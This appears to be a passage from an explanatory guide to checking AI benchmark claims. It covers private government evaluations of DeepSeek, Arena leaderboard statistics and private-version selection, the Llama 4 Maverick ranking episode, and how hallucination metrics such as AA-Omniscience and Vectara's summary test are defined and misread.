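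As with other private tests, outsiders can't check PortBench for errors. To reduce this problem, Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private but publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works this way. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

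Truong and colleagues describe how NIST, CAISI's parent agency, similarly tests face recognition software on images that vendors never see, while publishing its protocols and results. PortBench doesn't yet meet that standard. CAISI promised an in-depth description in May 2026, but its July assessment still described the benchmark in only two sentences.

Private tests raise a fairness problem too. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but queried the American ones through cloud services. Truong and colleagues warn that testing a model through a cloud service means sending it the questions, which the company could record. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did so, and CAISI may have terms that forbid it. But if any questions did leak, they could have helped only the closed models.

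The harness is another possible source of error. CAISI's matching GPQA Diamond score makes a faulty server unlikely, and every model had the same agent software and budgets. But that software may suit some models better than others, and DeepSeek might have scored higher on PortBench with tools designed for it. This could affect the coding and hacking results, but it can't explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2 if the model is simply given the puzzles as questions.

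The most serious doubt concerns CAISI's political mandate, because officials have used its findings to promote American AI. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". According to the same announcement, a presidential plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

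CAISI says it committed to its whole suite in advance and didn't choose benchmarks based on results, which is the right protection against selective reporting. It also published all nine scores, including those where DeepSeek did well. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding it would probably have left out if it were trying to make DeepSeek look bad.

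Committing to the suite before testing V4 Pro was a limited safeguard, because CAISI could already know where Chinese models tended to be weak. Its 2025 evaluation had found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, and those two domains make up two-fifths of the weight in the 2026 comparison. This isn't evidence of bad faith, since an office concerned with national security has good reasons to test hacking. But evaluators sympathetic to DeepSeek would have chosen a different suite, even if they had also committed to it in advance.

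CAISI's presentation is also open to the criticism CAISI makes of DeepSeek. One of its charts sets the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report beside a selection from CAISI's suite, which CAISI labels as tests on which V4 Pro lags. A reader who looks only at that chart will overestimate the difference between the two sets of tests, so the full table is a much better guide.

### How far behind open models are on public and private tests

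If open models' scores were accurate on private tests but inflated on public ones, the models would lag further on the private tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro seem to fit that pattern. The model trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of 1.4 points on the seven public tests and 16.5 points on the two with restricted questions.

But the public tests in that group are also mostly easier. Both models scored above 90% on the three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only public test that was hard for both models, and DeepSeek trailed by 14 points on it, almost as much as on the restricted tests. Difficulty could therefore explain much of the contrast without any contamination. Separating the effects of difficulty and contamination would take public and private versions of the same test, matched as carefully as GSM1k was to GSM8K.

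Estimates of the overall lag vary as well.

| Open-weight model | Basis for the comparison | Lag, months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's suite | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's suite | About 6 | CAISI |
| Open models generally | Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks | About 4 | Mozilla |
| Open models generally | Length of task completed, from METR's data | 4.4 | Mozilla |
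| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis's scores | About 3 | Raschka |

The two Mozilla figures come from the September edition of its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). METR is a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled human. It keeps most of its tasks private, so a lag of 4.4 months on its tests counts against the idea that private tests always put open models much further behind. Mozilla has campaigned for open software since its founding and fitted the trend itself, so its figure needs an independent check too.

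The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how many days after a closed model an open model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Mozilla and Raschka compare open models with closed ones, and the dates run from April to December. The fall in the lag from eight months to three could mean that open models were catching up, that the later indexes were easier for them, or both. The first two rows are easier to compare because they cover the same model in the same month. Changing the tests changed that model's lag by about six months.

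## Checking claims of first place on a leaderboard

A checker can confirm a model's score by running the model, but a claim to be "state of the art" also depends on every rival's score, how the ranking combines its tests, and the date. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. That may well have been right at the time, but by December Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models in Raschka's figures.

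First place can change hands much faster than that. On Chatbot Arena, LMArena's voting site, now called Arena, a Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024. An OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Google model took the lead back the next day (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). New models also join often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists 13 additions to the main text ranking in September 2026.

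### How votes become ratings

Arena counts only the votes that visitors cast before learning which two models they are comparing. Some models face stronger opponents than others, so Arena can't rank them simply by the share of votes they win.

Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. Each model i gets a strength π, and the probability that it beats model j is

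P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes. If three models have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, the first should beat the second 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of the time, and the second should beat the third 67% of the time. The first should beat the third 86% of the time, which the software can calculate even if voters never compare those two directly.

Arena then converts strengths to ratings on the same kind of scale that CAISI uses, where each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes. A model 10 points ahead should win only about 51%, so the leader of a close ranking loses almost half the votes against the runner-up.

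Factors unrelated to the answers also bias the votes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these chats, voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them.

Since the ratings come from a limited number of votes, each has a confidence interval. Arena uses the intervals to give every model a rank spread, from the best place it could plausibly hold to the worst:

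- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

Here is an invented ranking that includes Heron-2.

| Model | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,462 | 1,454–1,470 | 1–3 |
| Model B | 1,455 | 1,446–1,464 | 1–4 |
| Heron-2 | 1,450 | 1,440–1,460 | 1–4 |
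| Model C | 1,441 | 1,433–1,449 | 2–4 |
| Model D | 1,425 | 1,418–1,432 | 5–5 |

Model A's developer can say that the model has the highest rating, but the votes don't rule out third place. The spread is a cautious measure, because two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. But it accounts only for chance in the votes, and a developer can raise its odds of getting a high rating by chance if it enters many versions of a model.

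### Picking the best of many entries

Suppose a developer privately enters N versions of a model that are all equally good, and publishes only the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the true level plus random noise, which we can treat as independent and normally distributed with standard error σ. The highest is below a given level only if all N are, so the probability that it is less than x standard errors above the true level is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single entry. The average excess of the highest rating is then

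σ × N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. For 27 entries this comes to almost exactly 2σ. A single entry has only a 2% chance of scoring more than 2σ too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 46%.

To turn σ into rating points, we can assume that a model's opponents have known ratings and are about as good as it is. The standard error after n votes is then about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

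| Equally good entries | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In rating points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A gain of thirteen points would put Heron-2 ahead of Model A. The gain is larger when each entry has fewer votes, and most of it comes from the first ten entries.

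In practice the versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise is still 6.3, the highest rating will be about 24 points above the versions' average. About 17 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and the other 7 are luck, which new votes would remove.

### Private entries and unequal access to votes

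Singh and colleagues investigated whether developers were doing this. Their study covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025 and drew on records of about 2 million contests. Arena's public data leave out the private entries, so the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private entries to Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google between January and March. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer.

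The researchers also entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The two copies of this open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. That gave them a motive to find it unfair, but also the access they needed to run the experiment.

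They also complain that some developers got far more data from Arena. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while a model from the startup Reka took part in at most 3.3%. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but one whose model runs on another company's servers, as is common for open-weight developers, may have to ask Arena for a 20% share.

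The prompts are useful for training because voters repeat some of them, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much training on such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

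| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B, % | MMLU score, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The paper's most quoted figure, a relative gain of "up to 112%", is the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, which only brought the model level with Llama. The MMLU scores didn't improve, so the training seems to have taught the model to give answers that this kind of judge prefers on this kind of prompt. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, misreads the figure as meaning that access to the data can double a model's Arena score.

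Arena also stops showing older models, which can distort the ranking of those that remain. The researchers counted 205 of the 243 models as quietly retired, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. Retirement does harm mainly when the kinds of question voters ask change, and the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift between two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

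### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. Its strongest objection is that the simulated gain of about 100 points from private testing depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. That criticism is fair, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives inconsistent figures. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 entries in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although more entries should give a larger gain.

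LMArena estimated that luck alone would add about 11 points for 50 entries with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, so a gain of 10 to 15 points from luck seems about right. A gain of that size can change which model ranks first, although LMArena calls it minimal.

The reply also notes that the two identical Aya models had overlapping confidence intervals, so their ratings didn't really conflict. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings benefits even when the difference, here 17 points, is due to chance.

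On data access, LMArena says open models took part in 40.9% of contests and accuses the researchers of counting only 8.8%. Most of the disagreement is about definitions, because the lower figure covers only models whose developers also publish their data and code. Adding the paper's separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew about the option, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. LMArena also objects to the 112% figure because a language model, rather than people, judged the answers. ArenaHard rankings closely match Arena's, but they may match less well for a model trained specifically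 on Arena data.

LMArena also promised to mark retired models, state that developers may test several versions, and label a rating "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten at once. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. But if Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, the new ones will only partly correct a rating inflated by luck. A model with 3,000 earlier votes and 2,000 new ones would keep about three-fifths of that inflation. A rating based only on votes cast after the release would avoid this. Arena is able to calculate one, since in July 2026 it recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

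Arena has since become a large business, which makes its independence more of a concern. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model. A version listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that this version was tuned for conversation and wasn't the one people could download.

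When Arena's operators added the released model, "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct", to the ranking, it came in below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder (2025) reported that it was in 32nd place on 12 April, 30 places below the experimental version, but warned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

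Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the correct name. But readers had no notice that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed their policy.

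Maverick probably fell 30 places because the two versions were different models and voters preferred the one Meta didn't release. Luck in choosing among Meta's 27 private entries is unlikely to explain so large a fall, since in Cohere's experiment a 17-point difference due to luck changed the ranking by only four places. As with the private version of Reflection 70B, users couldn't rely on the good result to judge the files they could download.

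In a January 2026 Financial Times interview quoted by The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and may have had grievances, but the remark fits what outsiders had already found on Arena. It also suggests a wider problem, since a table headed with one model's name may contain scores from several. The quoted remarks don't identify the other benchmarks.

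### When the average hides the losses

Most state-of-the-art claims rest on an average over several tests. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Oh (2026) examined what such an average can support. Oh compared the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards (14 on two of them) in pairs, and asked three questions about the model with the better average in each pair.

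1. Is its lead large compared with how much the lead varies from test to test? Oh divides the average lead by the standard deviation of the leads on the individual tests, and the result must be more than 0.2.
2. Does it win more than 60% of the tests?
3. Does it stay ahead unless someone removes more than 20% of the tests, starting with its best ones?

For example, on the ten benchmarks in the table for Heron-2, its rival led by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The ratio of the two is 0.42, which passes the first check. The rival also passes the third check, because it stays ahead until three of the tests are removed. But it fails the second, because it won only five tests. The accurate claim would be that the rival has the higher average.

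Some of Oh's results are below.

| Leaderboard | What it ranks | Tests averaged | Pairs that fail at least one check, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 39 |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 44 |
| Open VLM | Models that read images | 29 | 42 |
| VBench | Video generators | 16 | 54 |
| TabArena (two-way classification) | Models for data in tables | 30 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench (squared error) | Forecasting models | 72 | 75 |

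Oh concludes that more than half of comparisons between top models fail at least one check. This holds for the ten leaderboards combined, but the forecasting and tabular data leaderboards raise the figure. For the two leaderboards that rank language models, the figure is about 42%.

The scoring rule can affect leaderboard results as much as the models do. Squared errors give extra weight to a few very bad forecasts. When the leaderboard used absolute errors instead, with the same forecasting models and data, the failure rate fell from 75% to 62%.

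Rankings are least secure when the top models' scores are close. On HELM MMLU, the first two models were only 0.07 percentage points apart, and pairs from the top ten failed more often than pairs from a wider group. The failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

A failed check doesn't make a claim false. A model that is excellent at mathematics and average elsewhere may fail the second check because the benchmark covers many unrelated skills, and a mathematician might still be right to choose it. Oh doesn't want the checks to become requirements and suggests that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown.

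### Judging a rank claim

Much of the work can be done from public pages, before the checker runs any model.

1. Write down the leaderboard, the category, the date and the group of rivals. "Best open-weight model under 10 billion parameters on 3 March" is a claim that a checker can test.
2. Compare the name of the ranked entry with the name of the downloadable files, and do the same for each row of a score table. If they differ, the released model has no rank until someone tests it.
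3. Find out who measured the rivals' scores, and check for newer versions of the rivals.
4. On a voting leaderboard, use the rank spread. If it runs from 1 to 4, the claim that survives is "among the top four".
5. Ask how many versions the developer entered. If it won't say, wait for a rating based on votes from after the release, or see whether the lead would survive a deduction of two standard errors, the average luck with 27 entries.
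6. On a leaderboard that averages tests, count how many the leader wins and take away its best few results.
7. Read the operator's record of changes before comparing ranks from different dates. In October 2026 Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and many models moved although nobody had altered them.

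## Checking truthfulness and hallucination claims

Suppose the developer of Heron-2 says that the model "rarely hallucinates". Testers use "hallucination", and its opposite, "truthfulness", in three senses, so the developer may mean that Heron-2 doesn't repeat common falsehoods, that it gets facts right or admits it doesn't know them, or that it sticks to a text the user supplies. The tests for these also differ in how they treat a refusal to answer.

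| Test | What the model gets | What counts as a failure | What happens if the model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (written answers) | A question that invites a popular misconception | A false statement | The answer counts as truthful |
| SimpleQA | A short factual question | A wrong answer | The grader records it separately |
| AA-Omniscience | A specialist factual question | A wrong answer | The model neither gains nor loses points |
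| Vectara's summary test | A text to summarise | A statement the text doesn't support | The text doesn't count towards the model's rate |

A true statement can still count as a hallucination when a model is tested on summarising. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, asked DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to summarise a short text about the programme *Weekly Idol*. R1 called it a South Korean show, according to Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* That would be correct in a test of factual knowledge, but Vectara counted it as a hallucination because the text didn't mention South Korea. Conversely, a model that accurately summarises an article full of errors passes Vectara's test.

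The scores can also be very far apart. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, had a hallucination rate of 7.7% on Vectara's test but 83% on AA-Omniscience, according to mr-branding (2025), a blog that relayed Artificial Analysis's figures, for the latter. The blog is a weak source, but the 83% is plausible because Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model from 2025, had a rate of 74%. R1-0528's two rates don't conflict, because the 7.7% is a share of summaries and the 83% is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

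### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced it in 2021, with 817 questions that people often get wrong because they believe a myth, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A written answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering "I don't know" every time, so the graders also rated how informative each answer was. The best model in the original study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones.

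Many testers used the multiple-choice version because it doesn't need a grader. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option about 80% of the time with the question hidden, because the true and false options differed in ways that had nothing to do with the question. A model could therefore score high without knowing which beliefs were myths. The test's creators responded with a revised version that has one true and one false answer to each question. This removes the shortcut but not the risk of contamination, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021.

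Hugging Face dropped TruthfulQA from its leaderboard of open models in 2024. Artificial Analysis's catalogue of more than 30 evaluations doesn't list it either, though it still includes old tests such as MATH-500. If a new release report gives a high TruthfulQA score, a checker should find out which version the developer used, and shouldn't treat the score as evidence of how well the model recalls facts or summarizes text.

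### Recalling facts or admitting ignorance

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short questions, each with a single agreed answer. A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a developer publishes only the share of correct answers, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave this incentive to guess as a reason for building a test that deducts points for wrong answers.

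That test is AA-Omniscience. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took from authoritative academic and industry sources. An AI grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures:

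- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions and give no partial answers.

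| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 53 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Abstained | 30 | 17 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 30/60 = 50% | 30/47 = 64% |
| Net score | +10 | +23 |

Model A and Model B each give 30 wrong answers. Model B gives 13 more right answers, yet its hallucination rate is 14 points worse. This is because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Model B has fewer of those questions.

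The rate is still useful because it measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. But it can't show how many false answers a user will receive, and a developer can lower it by making the model abstain more often. A checker should ask for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which are enough to calculate all the other measures.

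The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess changes its expected score by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Under this score, a model with a 55% chance of being right should answer. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when p is above k/(1 + k). For a pharmacist who considers a wrong dose nine times as bad as a right one is useful, that threshold is 90%. A model tuned for the best net score would guess far too often for that pharmacist.

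Both tests assume the model has no web search. With search, it can look up the fact or find the benchmark's answers online.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the model with its predecessor, K2.6. Accuracy rose from 33% to 46% and the net score from +6 to +18, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%.

The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly is its hallucination rate times the share it didn't answer correctly. This is about 26% for K2.6 (0.39 × 67%) and 28% for K3 (0.51 × 54%), so K3 is almost a real case of Model B.

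| Model | Right, % | Wrong, % | Neither, % | Hallucination rate, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 43 | 25 | 64 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 | 39 | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 | 51 | +18 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 61 | 21 | 18 | 55 | +40 |

The "wrong" and "neither" columns, K2.5's accuracy, and Fable 5's net score are calculated from the published figures, so they may be off by a point. K2.5's rate and net score come from a January article by Artificial Analysis (2026).

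The hallucination rate fell by 25 points from K2.5 to K2.6, and this improvement was real. K2.6 answered hardly any more questions correctly, but it gave far fewer wrong answers because it abstained more. K3 correctly answered many of the questions K2.6 had abstained on, and gave only slightly more wrong answers. K3 is a better choice than K2.6 unless a wrong answer does roughly ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

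Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* is more critical and describes K3 as "attempting more and getting more wrong". This is barely true, since wrong answers rose by about one or two per 100 questions while right answers rose by 13. The article also wrongly says that the net score weights accuracy gains more than hallucinations, when one wrong answer cancels one right answer. And it treats Fable 5's rate as worse than K3's, although Fable 5 gave fewer wrong answers. Kili sells evaluation and data-labelling services, so it benefits if readers believe that public benchmarks are not enough.

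The article argues more convincingly, citing a 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, that most benchmarks encourage guessing. But its conclusion that higher accuracy brings more hallucination for structural reasons seems too strong. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong. Gemini would be much safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Fable 5.1.

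Artificial Analysis ran its July test through Moonshot's own service because Moonshot hadn't yet released K3's weights, so the result isn't quite a test of an open-weight model. The weights are now public, but the results on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page can't confirm the July figures because they come from a different set of questions, with the model at low reasoning effort. Those results imply a hallucination rate of 77%.

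In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing the 600 it had already published and those that had become too easy. It then added new questions and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version, so a developer who compares a new score with a rival's old one will get a misleading result.

The new version also has a check for contamination, because it includes both public and private questions. At launch, the net scores of 86 models differed by an average of only 0.2 points between the two sets. Since the sets started out about equally hard, a model that later does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them.

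### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara's test measures faithfulness, which matters most when a company uses a model to answer questions from its own files. As of August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* described the following procedure.

1. Vectara asked each model to summarise 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the facts in the text.
2. It kept the 831 documents that every model had summarised.
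3. Its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), gave each summary a score from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (consistent with the text).
4. Summaries with a score below 0.5 counted as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate was their share of the total.

A summary fails if it contains even one invented detail, and ten errors count the same as one. A model that writes longer summaries therefore has more chances to fail.

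R1-0528's two rates show that Vectara goes too far in calling the result a good analogue for how truthful models are overall. A model can summarise a text faithfully without knowing the subject, and one that knows a great deal may be more likely to add information that isn't in the text.

### DeepSeek R1 and V3

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1, compared with 3.9% for V3, an earlier model without R1's long reasoning. Vectara also had pairs of general-purpose language models judge the models' summaries, using a method from Google's FACTS benchmark.

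| Judge | R1, % | V3, % | R1's rate divided by V3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

R1 did worse under every judge, but the difference was large only under HHEM. With about 1,000 summaries per model, the gaps in the last three rows are each about 1.5 standard errors, so none would be convincing alone.

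To find out why the judges disagreed, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people then read both summaries of each article. They separated out "benign" hallucinations, which are claims that the article doesn't support but that are true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept.

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
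| R1's 50 summaries | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| V3's 50 summaries | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Most of R1's excess came from adding true details. It added that the plants were cannabis in a report about "plants" found in a "grow house", and the name COVID-19 in one about a disease spreading in March. Without the benign cases, the two models were almost level, at 13 and 12.

Applying those proportions to the original rates gives about 4.0% for R1 (14.3 × 13/46) and 2.5% for V3 (3.9 × 12/19), close to what the language-model judges found. These estimates are rough because Vectara chose articles on which the two models differed, and it warns that this may have made the benign share too high. But they suggest that the judges mostly disagreed about whether a true addition counts as a hallucination.

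For some uses, a correct detail that isn't in the source text should still count as a hallucination. R1 was right about the cannabis, but a model that adds details will sometimes add false ones, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell which details came from the text. For a casual news digest, the same additions might be welcome. The checker has to define hallucination before the test, since R1 looks either slightly worse than V3 or nearly four times as bad depending on the definition.

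Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. When it put R1's chain of thought into V3's prompt, V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. Asking V3 to think step by step reduced it to 1.5%. Reasoning before writing therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, and Vectara could only guess that the cause was something in R1's training.

### DeepSeek's claim for R1-0528

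DeepSeek released R1-0528 at the end of May 2025. According to GDN Online, the company said in a WeChat post that the model's hallucination rate had fallen by about 45–50% in scenarios such as rewriting and summarising. Verdict's *DeepSeek R1-0528 update enhances AI reasoning capabilities* reports the same figures. Neither article names a test, a set of documents or a judge, so readers can't reproduce DeepSeek's measurement from them.

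An independent result does exist for one of the two tasks. Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard lists R1 at 14.3% and R1-0528 at 7.7%, a relative fall of

1 − 7.7/14.3 = 46%.

This reduction is within DeepSeek's claimed range of 45–50%. The rates correspond to about 119 and 64 hallucinated summaries out of 831, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 28% to 60%. A substantial reduction is therefore well supported, but the specific 45–50% range is not. R1-0528 also wrote much longer summaries, averaging 139 words instead of 77, which makes the improvement more impressive. Vectara's figures don't cover rewriting.

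The match with DeepSeek's figure is so close that DeepSeek may have used Vectara's test or a similar one. Vectara had published the source documents and an open version of its detector, so this wasn't a held-out test. There is no evidence that DeepSeek trained against it, but a private set of documents would have been a stronger check.

It is also unclear which hallucinations disappeared. If about 70% of those in R1's summaries were benign, they accounted for about 10 percentage points of its hallucination rate, more than the entire 6.6-point drop. DeepSeek could have achieved the whole reduction by teaching the model to stop adding true details, without making it any less likely to state something false. The only way to find out is to have people review the summaries again.

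The claim was about an improvement over R1, which had a high hallucination rate. R1-0528's rate was still about twice that of the original V3. A March 2025 update had raised V3's rate from 3.9% to 8.0%, so DeepSeek's two lines of models ended up almost level. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, which tested both factual recall and faithfulness, rated DeepSeek's models as relatively weak at controlling hallucination. That rating is compatible with a large improvement over R1.

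Shortened versions of the claim are less accurate. NVIDIA's model card *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025) says the model has "reduced hallucination", without mentioning summaries. The same card includes DeepSeek's SimpleQA results, where the share of correct answers fell from 30.1% to 27.8%. R1-0528 may have made up more facts or abstained more often, but DeepSeek published only the share correct, so a reader can't tell which. The reduction in hallucination when summarising is no evidence that the model makes fewer factual errors.

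### Errors by the judge

Every rate in this comparison depends on an automatic judge, and judges make two kinds of error. If a judge misses a share m of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags a share f of the faithful ones, a model with a true rate t will have a measured rate of

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

Suppose a judge misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%. A model that really hallucinates in 1% of summaries will measure 2.8%, and one that hallucinates in 3% will measure 4.3%. The second model is three times as bad but looks only about one and a half times as bad, because false alarms make up much of both figures. If the checker knows the judge's error rates, the true rate is

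t = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

To estimate m and f, people have to label a random sample of summaries, including some that the judge passed. Vectara's 50 pairs show that a single correction may not suit every model, although they weren't a random sample of its summaries. HHEM agreed with the human readers on 88% of R1's summaries and only 70% of V3's. HHEM had probably passed most of the V3 summaries in this sample, yet people found hallucinations in 19 of them, so the 3.9% for V3 is likely too low.

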